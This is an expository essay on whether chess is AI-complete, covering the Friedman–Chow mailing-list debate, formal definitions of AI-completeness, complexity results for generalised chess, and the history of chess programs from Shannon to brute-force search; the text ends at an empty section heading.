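# Is chess AI-complete? Whether computers needed a decisive new idea to match the best human players

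## The question and the exchange that posed it

Computer chess is the design of programs that play chess, and for most of its history designers measured success by whether their programs could beat the best human players. In 1997 Garry Kasparov became the first world champion to lose a match to a computer, IBM's Deep Blue (Cardiff University, *Leave it to the Machines?*, 2023). By 2012, common opinion held that programs on ordinary laptops were far stronger than any human player (*The Singularity Is Here In Chess*, 2012). Nobody now seriously disputes that machines win at tournament speed, where each player has a few hours for the whole game. The open question is whether programmers needed a decisive new idea to get there, or whether known methods, faster hardware and steady refinement were enough.

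The mathematicians Harvey Friedman and Timothy Chow argued over a version of this question on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list between 2004 and 2010. Readers need some vocabulary from chess and chess programming to follow their argument.

### Engines, search and ratings

An engine is a program that plays chess. Every legal move leads to a position with legal moves of its own, so the possible continuations of a game branch like a tree. Programmers measure the depth of this tree in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a six-ply search looks three moves ahead for each side. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master (the title below grandmaster), puts the number of moves available in a typical position between 30 and 40. At 35 moves per position, two plies give 1,225 lines of play, four give about 1.5 million and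 six about 1.8 billion.

No machine can follow such a tree from the opening to the end of the game. An engine therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a rule that looks no further ahead. In a typical scheme a pawn counts 100 points, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The engine then works back from these scores to the move that secures the best result against the opponent's best replies. Late in the game it may not need an estimate, because it can look up the exact result in an endgame tablebase, a database that covers every position with at most a given number of pieces.

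In correspondence chess, players have days or sometimes weeks for each move. Häggström explains in *On chess and mathematics* that organisers allow players to consult engines because they cannot in practice stop them. A correspondence game today is usually between two humans, each with a computer.

Playing strength has a standard scale, the Elo rating. It rests on one assumption, that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected share of the points is

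E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. One can also read the formula backwards: a player who takes nine points out of ten from an opponent stands about 380 points higher. Players who score above the prediction gain rating points, and those who score below it lose them.

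The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, above Kasparov's peak of 2851, and Regan puts engines "far over 3000". An engine's rating is a good measure of its strength against other engines but only a rough one against people, because games between engines do not connect to the human scale, and humans and machines have played only a low number of hundreds of notable games under tournament conditions in some forty years.

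### The exchange, 2004 to 2010

At the start of 2004, matches between the best humans and the best engines were still ending in draws. Regan's list of results shows that Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002, and that Kasparov drew matches with two other engines in 2003. In *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, Friedman (2004), a logician at Ohio State University, asked what positional understanding is, meaning the judgement that a top player combines with tactical power. Two former world champions, Emanuel Lasker and Max Euwe, and a former correspondence world champion, Hans Berliner, had written books that derive good play from general principles. Friedman found that several principles often apply to the same position and conflict. A player then needs a higher principle to choose among them, and he could not extract one from the books.

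He described three possibilities for chess. First, it might be a rich science accessible only to those who have mastered tactics, the short sequences of threats and captures that a program finds at once. A player with the tactical skill of an average grandmaster could then develop deep new theories, useful at least in slow correspondence chess and in research on openings. Second, there might be nothing beyond tactics except conflicting rules of thumb, so that even the greatest players rely on ad hoc calculation, experience and concentration, and there is no insight of general interest to find. Third, as Friedman had once believed, there might be fundamental principles that a thinker could study without a lifetime of chess. In that case the existing books would resemble mathematics before it had exact definitions of its basic notions, and the few players who know or feel the true principles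 would keep quiet because it is to their advantage. He said he had no idea which was right.

Chow (2004) replied the next day that he thought the evidence pointed towards calculation. Chess generalised to boards of any size is "EXPTIME-complete", which implies that no algorithm can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Chow took this as a first sign that a hard core of tactics will always resist simple analysis. He also cited endgames that computers had solved exactly and whose correct moves seemed impossible to explain in concepts. He added that none of this ruled out a theory of chess, since comparable limits on what mathematicians can prove have not stopped them from building beautiful mathematics.

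Friedman (2004) answered that large boards had little to do with the question. He clarified that he hoped a player might learn from a great new theory how to judge quiet positions properly, and so be on the winning side when complications broke out. In programming terms, the human would have a better evaluation function than the engines. He did not expect even such a theory to reveal the best move in a crucial position without attention to the position's particulars.

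To check such intuitions, Chow (2004) listed in his next post observations that would persuade him that top players hold principles they cannot or will not state. They might play solved six-piece endgames almost perfectly without memorising gigabytes of variations, or succeed without heavy opening preparation, but they did neither. Friedman (2004), in *Chess as science?*, proposed a different check. A theory could single out certain positions as advantageous, perhaps against the recommendation of computers, and people could then play many games from those positions. If the side the theory favoured kept winning, even against humans with computers, that would show the theory was valuable. He also conjectured that some time this century someone will have such great insights into chess that they will "crush their opponents", in matches with or without computers allowed and, as in one of Chow's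 criteria, without serious work on openings.

Chow (2004) pointed out that nobody had yet done this, which suggested that the leading players had no secret insights to use. He recalled that Kasparov became worried about the result of his 1999 game against the rest of the world and enlisted a strong program and someone to operate it. This is a fair argument against hidden knowledge among the grandmasters of 2004, but it hardly affects the conjecture, which concerns someone who has not yet appeared.

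IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that engines were finally gaining the advantage over humans, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. In April 2007 Chow returned to the old debate in *AI-completeness*, asking whether one can demonstrate that chess is not AI-complete. A problem is AI-complete if solving it would supply the means to solve any problem that needs intelligence. Chow read Friedman as suggesting that nobody could demonstrate this yet, and paraphrased two of Friedman's remarks in support. One was that a team of grandmasters with postal time limits can easily beat any computer. The other was that during the next century someone may find a decisive new idea in chess and systematically defeat everyone who lacks it.

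Chow's second paraphrase differs slightly from Friedman's 2004 conjecture. Chow changed Friedman's claim that someone "will" have the insights to "may", dropped the condition about openings, and replaced a body of great insights with a single decisive idea. The last change matters most, because a player could in principle outclass the field through many small improvements in judgement, none of them decisive alone.

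Chow accepted the point about grandmasters at postal speed and therefore granted that chess was not quite "dead", his word for a game in which a machine can match the best human play. But he rejected the scenario of the decisive idea, believing that "it will not take any significant new ideas to kill it". He argued partly from Othello, where computers had passed humans with only a few concepts, and partly from the unintelligible play in solved chess endgames.

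An essay by the former champion Kasparov prompted Friedman's next version of the conjecture, in January 2010. The essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), described a 2005 "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter in a team with other players or with computers. In the passage reproduced in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), several groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers at once. Friedman (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, concluded that amateurs who use computers skilfully dominate top players who use them only competently. This suggested to him that human and computer abilities are "orthogonal", each supplying something that the other lacks. He then restated his conjecture in three forms: a player will come along with ideas so powerful that he or she consistently beats (1) other humans, (2) computers, or (3) humans who have computers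 to help them.

These forms require very different levels of playing strength. Someone who took nine points in ten from an opponent at Carlsen's peak would need a rating of about 3260, far beyond anything in human chess, and could still lose to an engine. The form about humans with computers is also stronger than the 2004 conjecture if, as the wording suggests, the great player has no computer. In 2004 Friedman spoke of matches "with or without computers allowed". When both sides may use engines, an insight only has to add something to what the engine provides, but a player without one would also have to overcome the opponent's engine.

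Chow (2010) thought that the partnership between humans and computers was fading. The freestyle tournament took place two years before the engine Rybka dominated the World Computer Chess Championship, and humans could contribute less and less. He expected further gains in strength to come mainly from the machines. In *AI Challenge*, Friedman (2017) remarked that AI had apparently found its own ways to play checkers, chess and Go, and that these are better than ours. He thus concedes that machines now play better, but he does not withdraw the conjecture, which has until the end of the century to come true.

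### Two claims and three standards

The phrase "new idea" is used for two different claims in this exchange. The first is that computers could not match the best human players until someone found a new concept for building chess programs. The second is that there is a decisive, still undiscovered idea in chess itself that would let anyone who had it systematically beat everyone who lacked it, computers included. Friedman conjectured only the second. Chow denied both in quick succession, moving from "significant new ideas" in general to the decisive idea with the words "in particular".

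The claims about chess and programming are connected. If someone found a decisive chess idea tomorrow, engines would begin to lose, and programmers would have to build the idea in or find a way for engines to discover it. But programmers might have needed a breakthrough to equal a human champion even if chess held no undiscovered idea and the champion knew no secret one. The two claims also require different evidence. One can test the programming claim against the record, because machines have already won and their designers have described how they work. The claim about chess is a prediction, and the absence of such a player so far is only weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would come from the structure of the game and from how the best human efforts fare against engines now.

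The answer also depends on how well a computer must play to count as matching human beings. The lowest standard is beating the world champion at tournament speed, which machines did in 1997 and again in 2006. The remaining questions about the programming claim at this level are therefore historical: which concepts the winning programs used, how old those concepts were, and how much of the programs' strength came from faster hardware.

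Chow's standard in 2007 was higher. A machine kills chess when it can equal "our most intelligent efforts", including those of people who have all the time they want. A writer in the magazine of the International Correspondence Chess Federation expected the best programs to surpass humans first in very fast games, later at normal tournament speed and much later in correspondence chess. As late as 2016, Chow referred the list to an article on correspondence chess and commented that humans had something to add to the partnership with engines. However, improving on an engine's choices with an engine's help is a smaller feat than beating one without help, and only the latter would show that machines fall short of unaided human effort.

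Chow predicted that computers could meet this higher standard without significant new ideas. A programmer could agree with him about Deep Blue but disagree about postal grandmasters. Friedman's conjecture implies that the standard can change. An engine that matched everything people knew about chess in 2007 would fall short again if someone later learned something decisive.

Perfect play is a third, far more demanding standard. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Hirschorn (2007) reminded Chow on the list that a game is normally called "solved" once someone has demonstrated this value for the starting position. Chow meant something stronger, a practical procedure that always finds a correct move. Regan reports that nearly everyone believes the starting position in chess is a draw, but a proof exists only for checkers. Friedman (1998),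 in *chess "theorems"*, conjectured that any proof from the standard axioms of set theory settling whether chess is a draw would need at least 2^100 symbols, a number with 31 digits.

Neither claim about new ideas requires the machines to play perfectly, and Chow expressly set perfect play aside. But the possibility of perfect play limits Friedman's conjecture. If the starting position is a draw, no insight can win from there against a player who never makes a losing mistake. A decisive chess idea can therefore exist only if engines still make such mistakes and a human can learn to provoke them regularly. An engine that always held the draw would refute the conjecture, even if it often missed chances to win.

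## What it would mean for chess to be AI-complete

Chow learned the term "AI-complete" from Joe Shipman, another contributor to the FOM list, and introduced it there as "imprecise but suggestive". The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo had coined it in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how much computing time problems require. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, writing that if we could solve any one problem in artificial intelligence, we could solve all the others. Much of the later disagreement about the term concerns the ways intelligence does not fit the analogy with NP-completeness.

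### The analogy with NP-complete problems

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a university wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. It can draw a point for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. It then has to colour the points with three colours, one for each time slot, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Turning every case of one problem into a case of another in this way is called a reduction. Anyone with a program for colouring points can use it to make timetables without knowing how it works.

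A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete, so a fast program for any one of them would yield fast programs for every problem in NP.

Applying this to intelligence requires specifying which problems belong to the class and what counts as a reduction. Early users of the term did neither. In the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, calling a problem *AI-complete* means that solving it presupposes human-level artificial intelligence and that it is "just too hard". The entry's examples are seeing and using language as well as a human does. Its 1991 and 2003 versions both reported that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context these tasks seem to require. People still use the term mainly to convey that a problem is difficult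 in a qualitative sense, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI-complete* page.

If chess is AI-complete in this informal sense, only a machine with human-level general intelligence can match the best players. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once made this claim about a future champion program.

### Chow's definition and the formal ones

Chow instead defined a problem as AI-complete if the methods used to produce an entity that solves it can also produce an entity that solves any problem requiring intelligence. He pointed out that this is not quite a reduction. In a reduction, the program that solves one problem is used to solve the other, as when the colouring program does the timetabling. Chow's definition requires only that the engineers' knowledge of how to build such entities carry over, so the chess engine itself would not have to be able to write a novel.

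Others tried to keep the reduction and define the class of problems exactly. Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed a definition in 2003, in work on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They called an AI problem hard if no current program solves it within a set time and with a set probability of success, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find. Hardness then depends on a consensus among researchers, as Yampolskiy observes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. It also depends on the date, since beating the world chess champion could not count as hard after 1997.

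In March 2007, a month before Chow's post, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir presented a model in which a computer can consult a human. The human serves as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers questions of a certain kind. In the simplest version, the answers are always right and take constant time. More complex versions allow for slow answers, errors, and people who do better when paid. The model divides the work of solving a problem between the human and the machine. By that measure, chess at tournament speed no longer requires any human work, though this does not show whether the methods that made that possible would work on other problems.

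Yampolskiy (2012) gave the definition closest to that of NP-completeness. His Human Oracle can compute anything that any human mind can compute. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. His proof is that any AI problem can be put to the machine as a question, with the solution expected as the reply.

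Yampolskiy's proof is convincing only if the judge insists on correct answers. A machine that has to pass for an ordinary person can answer a hard question about chess or algebra with "I don't know", as most people would. The task he has shown to be complete is closer to answering any question that some human can answer, which includes every other AI problem by definition.

Yampolskiy also concludes that chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. A rough count supports this. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which gives at most 13^64 arrangements. Even with the side to move and the castling rights added, a position carries fewer than 250 bits, about as much as thirty characters of plain text. A long question in a Turing test would not fit. Spreading the question over many positions would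 not help either, because the number of possible positions is finite and a program could in principle contain a table of all the answers. In the theory of polynomial time, the size of such a table counts as a constant, so access to a perfect chess player adds nothing to what polynomial-time algorithms can already do.

That argument shows that chess is not a complete problem in the strict sense, but it would have worked just as well in 1950, before anyone had built a serious chess program. The participants in the FOM debate wanted to know whether people who learned to build a chess champion would also learn to build other kinds of intelligence. None of them thought that one could translate a sentence by encoding it as a chess position, so Chow's definition is the useful one for their question.

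### The candidates of 2007

Chow offered two examples that he thought defensible, writing great novels and producing first-rate, original mathematics. Shipman replied that nobody can define a great novel precisely, and suggested bestselling novels instead, which are also very hard for humans to write. He called Turing's imitation game, the basis of the Turing test, "practically the definition of AI-complete". He also suggested translating English into Chinese, judged by a panel of people fluent in both languages, and recognizing Roman letters in every possible typeface, in text that may be gibberish, so that meaning can't be relied on to identify the letters. He thought Go was the most likely candidate among existing games with formal rules.

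Shipman then tried to invent a game with exact rules that would be AI-complete. In one proposal, each player writes a program of a fixed size and proves that it eventually stops, and the program that runs longest wins. He acknowledged that there may be no feasible way to find out who has won. In another, each player sets the other an equation, and the first to solve the opponent's equation wins. That game is easy to referee, but experts might draw every time because neither could solve the other's equation. A contributor signing as Hendrik answered Chow with a game in which players take turns adding axioms to a formal system. A player wins by showing that the opponent's latest axiom is redundant or that the axioms now contradict one another.

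These inventions were attempts to meet a challenge from Chow, who had conjectured that no two-player strategy game is AI-complete if a human can follow the course of play tolerably well, and had asked for a counterexample. Hendrik's game made Chow think that time matters. Great novels and first-rate mathematics take years, whereas a game of Go or a translation takes hours, even if the training takes years. If a task can be AI-complete only when people do it best in groups over many years, Go and similar games are automatically excluded. Chess at postal speed is an intermediate case, because a team of grandmasters with days for each move has some of the advantages of a research community. Chow conceded that humans were still ahead in this form of chess.

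John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, told the list that nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. In his reply to Chow and Shipman, he proposed as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language with expressions for "every" and "some", and a sentence in it is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its vocabulary. Someone who could always decide validity, and could also find examples of whatever a true sentence claims to exist, could solve any problem expressible in the language, including problems that use set theory. McCarthy warned that validity is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

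Shipman replied in the thread Chow had started that this makes the problem AI-hard, but that it is AI-complete only if Church's thesis fails for human computers. This version of Church's thesis holds that a machine can compute whatever a person can. If it is true, people cannot decide validity in general either. The problem then meets the second condition for completeness but not the first, which requires that intelligence can solve it.

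Hirschorn told Chow that original mathematics was demonstrably not AI-complete, at least if the criterion was publication in a highly ranked journal. He preferred the Continuum Hypothesis as a candidate, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. When Chow asked what exactly the problem was, Hirschorn (2007), in *AI-completeness (and settling CH)*, explained that he had meant the task of settling the hypothesis. He granted that it is unclear what settling it would involve, and offered any open problem of core mathematics instead. A single theorem is an awkward candidate because once a proof is published, a program can solve the problem by copying it.

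### What would refute the claim

Chow's clearest example of a problem that is not AI-complete is tic-tac-toe. We know how to build a perfect player, since a machine can follow every possible game to its end, but the methods leave us with "no clue" how to build something that does original mathematics. To make this argument about a problem, we need a program that solves it, an understanding of how the program was built, and at least one other task that requires intelligence and that the same methods do not solve. Mathematics does not have to be AI-complete for the argument to work, so Hirschorn's objection does not affect it.

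However, exhaustive search can in principle also find proofs. A program can list all strings of symbols in order of length and check each one until it reaches a proof of the desired theorem. This is useless in practice because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. A "method" in Chow's definition must therefore be something that people can carry out with the time and machinery they have. Otherwise, the exhaustive search that solves tic-tac-toe would also count as a method for doing a great deal of mathematics.

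Chess in 2007 differed from tic-tac-toe mainly in the first requirement. Chow doubted that anyone would argue that chess is AI-complete, but by his standard nobody yet had a solver. As long as Friedman's postal grandmasters or a program using his decisive idea might beat the existing engines, one could say that the engines' methods were not methods for solving chess.

Even with an undisputed solver in hand, the result depends on an ambiguity in Chow's wording. He speaks of "the methods" that produce a solver, as if there were only one set of them, but there may be many ways to build a chess champion. Write S(M, P) for "method M produces a solver for problem P", and G(M) for "method M can produce a solver for every problem that requires intelligence". The claim that P is AI-complete can then mean either of two things:

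- Every-method reading: for every feasible method M, if S(M, P), then G(M).
- Some-method reading: there is a feasible method M such that S(M, P) and G(M).

A single machine would refute the every-method reading of the claim that chess is AI-complete if it matched the best humans at chess using methods that were no help with mathematics or novels. That machine would not refute the some-method reading, because a more general method might also produce a chess champion. Refuting the some-method reading would require showing that no general method leads to strong chess.

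The some-method reading is too weak to be what Chow meant. If someone eventually finds a method for building machines that can do everything people can do, those machines will play tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe would then be AI-complete, along with chess and every other task people can perform, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Chow also infers that tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete from the existence of one narrow solver, and that inference is valid only on the every-method reading.

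The every-method reading also has a defect. If no feasible method solves P, the condition holds trivially and P counts as AI-complete, even if it has little to do with intelligence. McCarthy's validity problem would qualify for this reason alone. The membership condition that Shipman insisted on fixes this by requiring that P be a problem intelligence can solve.

A historical version of the claim is that the first method to succeed at chess would be a general one. People who expected a champion program to be intelligent in other ways probably had something like this in mind, since they were predicting what engineers would have to achieve first. This version is also false if a narrow program becomes champion before a general machine is built.

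None of this settles whether programmers needed a breakthrough. If chess had been AI-complete on the every-method reading, the builders of the first champion program would have had to build general intelligence, which would have been a programming breakthrough. But chess might have required a profound new concept even if it was not AI-complete, because the concept might have been useful only for chess. So Chow could be right that chess is not AI-complete and still be wrong that it would take no significant new ideas.

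### The theorem about large boards

The theorem Chow cited to Friedman in 2004, that chess generalised to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, can seem relevant here. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved it in 1981 for n-by-n boards. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. As before, a problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and since they reduce to generalised chess, it has none either. No such proof is known for NP-complete problems, which may still have fast algorithms.

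The theorem is about deciding who can force a win from an arbitrary position on an n-by-n board of any size. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) describes how the difficulty depends on the length of the win. Deciding whether a player can force mate within a fixed number of moves, say five, takes only polynomial time, because the number of legal moves in a position grows only as a power of n, and so does the number of five-move lines. If the move limit can also grow as a power of n, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is EXPTIME-complete only when the limit grows exponentially or there is no limit.

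Real chess is always played on 64 squares, so the list *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* describes it as a finite game and applies the EXPTIME result only to its generalisations. That result concerns how computing time grows with the size of the board, so it has no consequence for real chess.

The enormous number of possible games doesn't prove that chess is hard either. Fraenkel (2006) made this point with nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last token wins. Nim with 140 piles of up to 140 tokens has about 10^300 positions, yet a computer can find a winning move, if there is one, in seconds because the game has a simple strategy. Fraenkel, one of the theorem's two discoverers, thought chess was unlikely to have a comparable strategy, partly because of the theorem. But in a letter printed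 in Plus' *Editorial* (2006), a column of a mathematics magazine, he conceded that the theorem does not rule out an easy perfect strategy that somehow depends on the number 8. He also expected better programs to beat world champions more often, so he saw no conflict between the theorem and machines that beat every human.

The best case for the theorem's relevance is Chow's use of the solved endgames, which show that the complexity is already present on the ordinary board, not just on larger ones. This is reasonable evidence against a simple theory of perfect play, but it would be just as strong without the theorem.

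If Church's thesis holds for human computers, people are no more able than programs to play perfectly on boards of every size, so the theorem gives neither side an advantage. To match a grandmaster, a machine only needs to make mistakes no worse than the grandmaster's. Complexity classes are also a poor guide to how much intelligence a task requires. Chow noted that, with limits on the length of games and proofs, chess and Go appear to belong to a higher class, PSPACE, than the search for proofs, which is in NP. He still expected mathematics to be harder than these games for machines to master.

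## Why a conceptual breakthrough looked necessary

Chow's confidence in 2007 that chess needed no significant new ideas would have surprised many specialists a generation earlier. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many of them expected that a champion program would need a new way to represent what a master knows. Different writers supplied different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

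1. The tree of possible games is too large to search to the end, and a machine that examines every move can see only a few moves ahead.
2. Human masters examine very few positions and still play well, because they understand the position and so know which moves deserve attention.
3. To play as well as a master, a program must therefore acquire that understanding.
4. Nobody knows how to put such understanding into a program, so programmers need a new concept.

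### The size of the tree

The standard estimate of the number of possible chess games comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that each pair of moves offers roughly 10^3 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves on each side has 10^120 variations. He calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, which is an understatement, since the division gives about 10^106. A table listing the right move for every position was also impractical, because there are about 10^43 positions.

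Shannon therefore described two ways of searching only part of the tree. His type A program uses full-width search, which considers every legal move to a fixed depth. Even at a microsecond per position, a very optimistic speed for 1950, it would need more than 16 minutes to search the billion or so positions within three moves for each side. It would also play badly, because it would look only three moves ahead and might stop searching in the middle of an exchange of queens, scoring the position as if it were a queen ahead.

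Shannon's type B program searches selectively and adds two rules. The first makes the program follow each line for at least two moves, then stop once the position is reasonably calm, with no piece about to be captured, or after about ten moves. The second scores each move on whether it is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks score high, most other moves score low, and the required score rises as the search goes deeper. Shannon thought such a machine would play a fairly strong game at about human speed.

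Shannon believed that a computer could play decent chess without a breakthrough, but he was dissatisfied with his own design. He compared it to a beginner who knows some principles and calculates with tremendous energy and accuracy but has no experience. A master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and is guided by those that resemble the position on the board. Shannon believed that a program could use such situations too, and would be much more efficient if it did. But a computer would need an explicit description of each situation with all its exceptions, whereas a person can grasp the general idea from one or two examples.

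### How masters choose a move

Shannon took his evidence about masters from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong player who asked people to think aloud while they chose a move. In the record Shannon reproduced, a master examined 16 variations, up to nine plies long, and considered 44 positions in all. The type A program would have examined more than twenty million times as many positions.

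De Groot also found that grandmasters chose better moves than ordinary strong players, but did not search much deeper or consider many more possibilities. A clearer difference appeared when he showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. The best players placed nearly every piece correctly, while weaker players made many more errors.

William Chase and Herbert Simon refined this experiment in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a position from a real game, with about two dozen pieces, the master could place around sixteen from memory and the beginner around four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. A better overall memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognises familiar groups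 of pieces, which they called chunks. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated from a computer simulation that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

Chase and Simon tested only three people, and remembering a position is not the same as finding a good move in it. But their results fitted de Groot's records well. Together they made a strong case that human skill depends on knowledge that directs attention, and that this knowledge consists mostly of patterns players have never put into words.

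### From human masters to machines

Researchers who wanted to understand the mind naturally concluded that a strong program would need the knowledge human players have. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program proposed moves only to serve goals such as keeping the material balanced or controlling the centre. They expected progress to come from better goals and rules of thumb.

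The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted much of the same psychology but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In a 1965 report and a 1972 book, he argued that a master first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the position by perceiving it as a whole, and only then "counts out" particular moves. Programs could only count out. Dreyfus did not think better rules would fix this, because he denied that zeroing in consists of following rules. He therefore believed that programmers could not find the new concept they were looking for within their approach. The program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, which embarrassed him but did not bear on his argument, since he was not a strong player.

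Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he discussed de Groot's work on how masters perceive the board. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes Hofstadter's question of whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. There might be programs that could beat anyone, but they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter labelled this a speculation, and Davis remembers finding it far-fetched even at the time. But it follows naturally from the belief that mastery requires understanding and that nothing could understand only chess.

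### Programs built on knowledge

Nearly all early programs were selective. Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM reported the first complete working program in 1958. It picked seven plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, which gave 2,401 final positions instead of the around 800,000 that a full-width search would have reached. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs remained the most popular kind until the 1970s.

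The selective programs played poorly because, as *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) explains, they often threw out good moves along with the bad ones. A selector must be extremely reliable because its errors accumulate. If it keeps the best move in 95 per cent of positions and its errors are independent, it will keep the whole of an eight-ply line, which requires eight such choices, only about two times in three. The discarded moves are also often the ones that decide games. Shannon had warned that a move that seems to give away a piece is frequently very strong.

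One response was to give programs much more knowledge. The most substantial proposal of the 1960s was a twenty-nine-point plan by the statistician Jack Good. Tony Marsland recalls in his history of computer chess (1990) that nobody claimed to have built a program from such designs. Some of the points were too naive, and it was unclear how a programmer should begin to implement others.

Mikhail Botvinnik, an engineer who was world champion for most of the period from 1948 to 1963, tried to program his own way of thinking. His program Pioneer looked for paths along which a piece could reach a target. It built a zone around each path from the other pieces that could help or interfere in time, and it searched only moves that belonged to a zone. In 1977 it solved a difficult endgame study, and Botvinnik reported that it searched only about 200 positions to do so. He worked on Pioneer for many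 years but never got it ready to compete in a tournament.

Hans Berliner, the correspondence champion whose book Friedman had consulted, wrote a tactics program for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1974. When a line failed, the program worked out why, then went back and considered only moves that dealt with the cause. A person does much the same on noticing that a plan loses a knight. The program could solve combinations by searching small trees, but it analysed only tactics and was little help in quiet positions.

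David Wilkins completed PARADISE at Stanford University at the end of the 1970s. It used around 200 rules, each of which recognised a pattern on the board and suggested a response. The program formed plans from these suggestions and searched only to check whether a plan worked. Its search trees contained tens or hundreds of positions, like a master's, and it found combinations as deep as 19 plies, far beyond the reach of full-width programs at the time. However, Wilkins designed it for sharp middlegame positions that contained a winning combination.

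That restriction largely explains why none of these programs became a strong player of whole games. In a sharp position, a few patterns can point to the solution, and a program can confirm that it has won something. Most positions in a game have no such solution, so the player has to choose among several reasonable moves while making sure that none of them loses to a tactical trick. A program with 200 rules for attacking is poorly equipped to do that.

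Speed was the other difficulty. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991) attribute the poor results of knowledge-based approaches to the time needed to apply the knowledge. They add that most recent researchers who used chess to test AI techniques had worked on only a small part of the game, and so had largely avoided the efficiency problem. Jonathan Schaeffer, a panel member, observed that no competitive program used standard methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. In the time a knowledge-based program took to analyse one position thoroughly, a simpler one could evaluate thousands.

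Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, hoped to avoid this problem. His program Morph learned patterns of attack and defence from its own games, along with an estimate of each pattern's value. He let it look only one ply ahead to stay close to the psychology of human players. After three months he reported encouraging signs but no wins against strong opponents.

### The change of method

Meanwhile, some programmers had stopped making their programs choose which moves to search. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University switched their program to full-width search with Chess 4.0 in 1973, and a later version won the world computer championship in 1977. Robert Hyatt's Blitz began as a selective program, but according to Marsland, in the volume that Thompson introduced, the time saved by skipping moves was often not worth the risk. A faster computer let Hyatt search every move while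 keeping much of the chess knowledge that took the program a lot of computing time. Renamed Cray Blitz, the program won the world title in 1983. Marsland's own selective program, Awit, had its best result that year, when it tied for second place in a tournament.

The 1980 world computer chess championship allowed a more direct comparison of chess knowledge and search depth. Belle, Ken Thompson's machine with special chess circuits, tied for first with Chaos and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence up to that time that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, an idea he said people in artificial intelligence had been slow to accept. One playoff is weak evidence, but results over the next decade supported the same conclusion. Thompson wrote that the three programs described in the book, which were among the strongest of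 1990, had no real secrets and were all "intensive applications of technology and known techniques".

Two builders of knowledge-based programs, Berliner and Wilkins, also changed their minds, at least about what wins games. Berliner and Carl Ebeling went on to develop Hitech, which ran on custom chips and was one of the strongest machines of the later 1980s. Wilkins told the panel of Levinson and colleagues that chess had turned out to be small enough for brute force to dominate, and recommended that researchers interested in planning and reasoning turn to Go.

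### The forecasts

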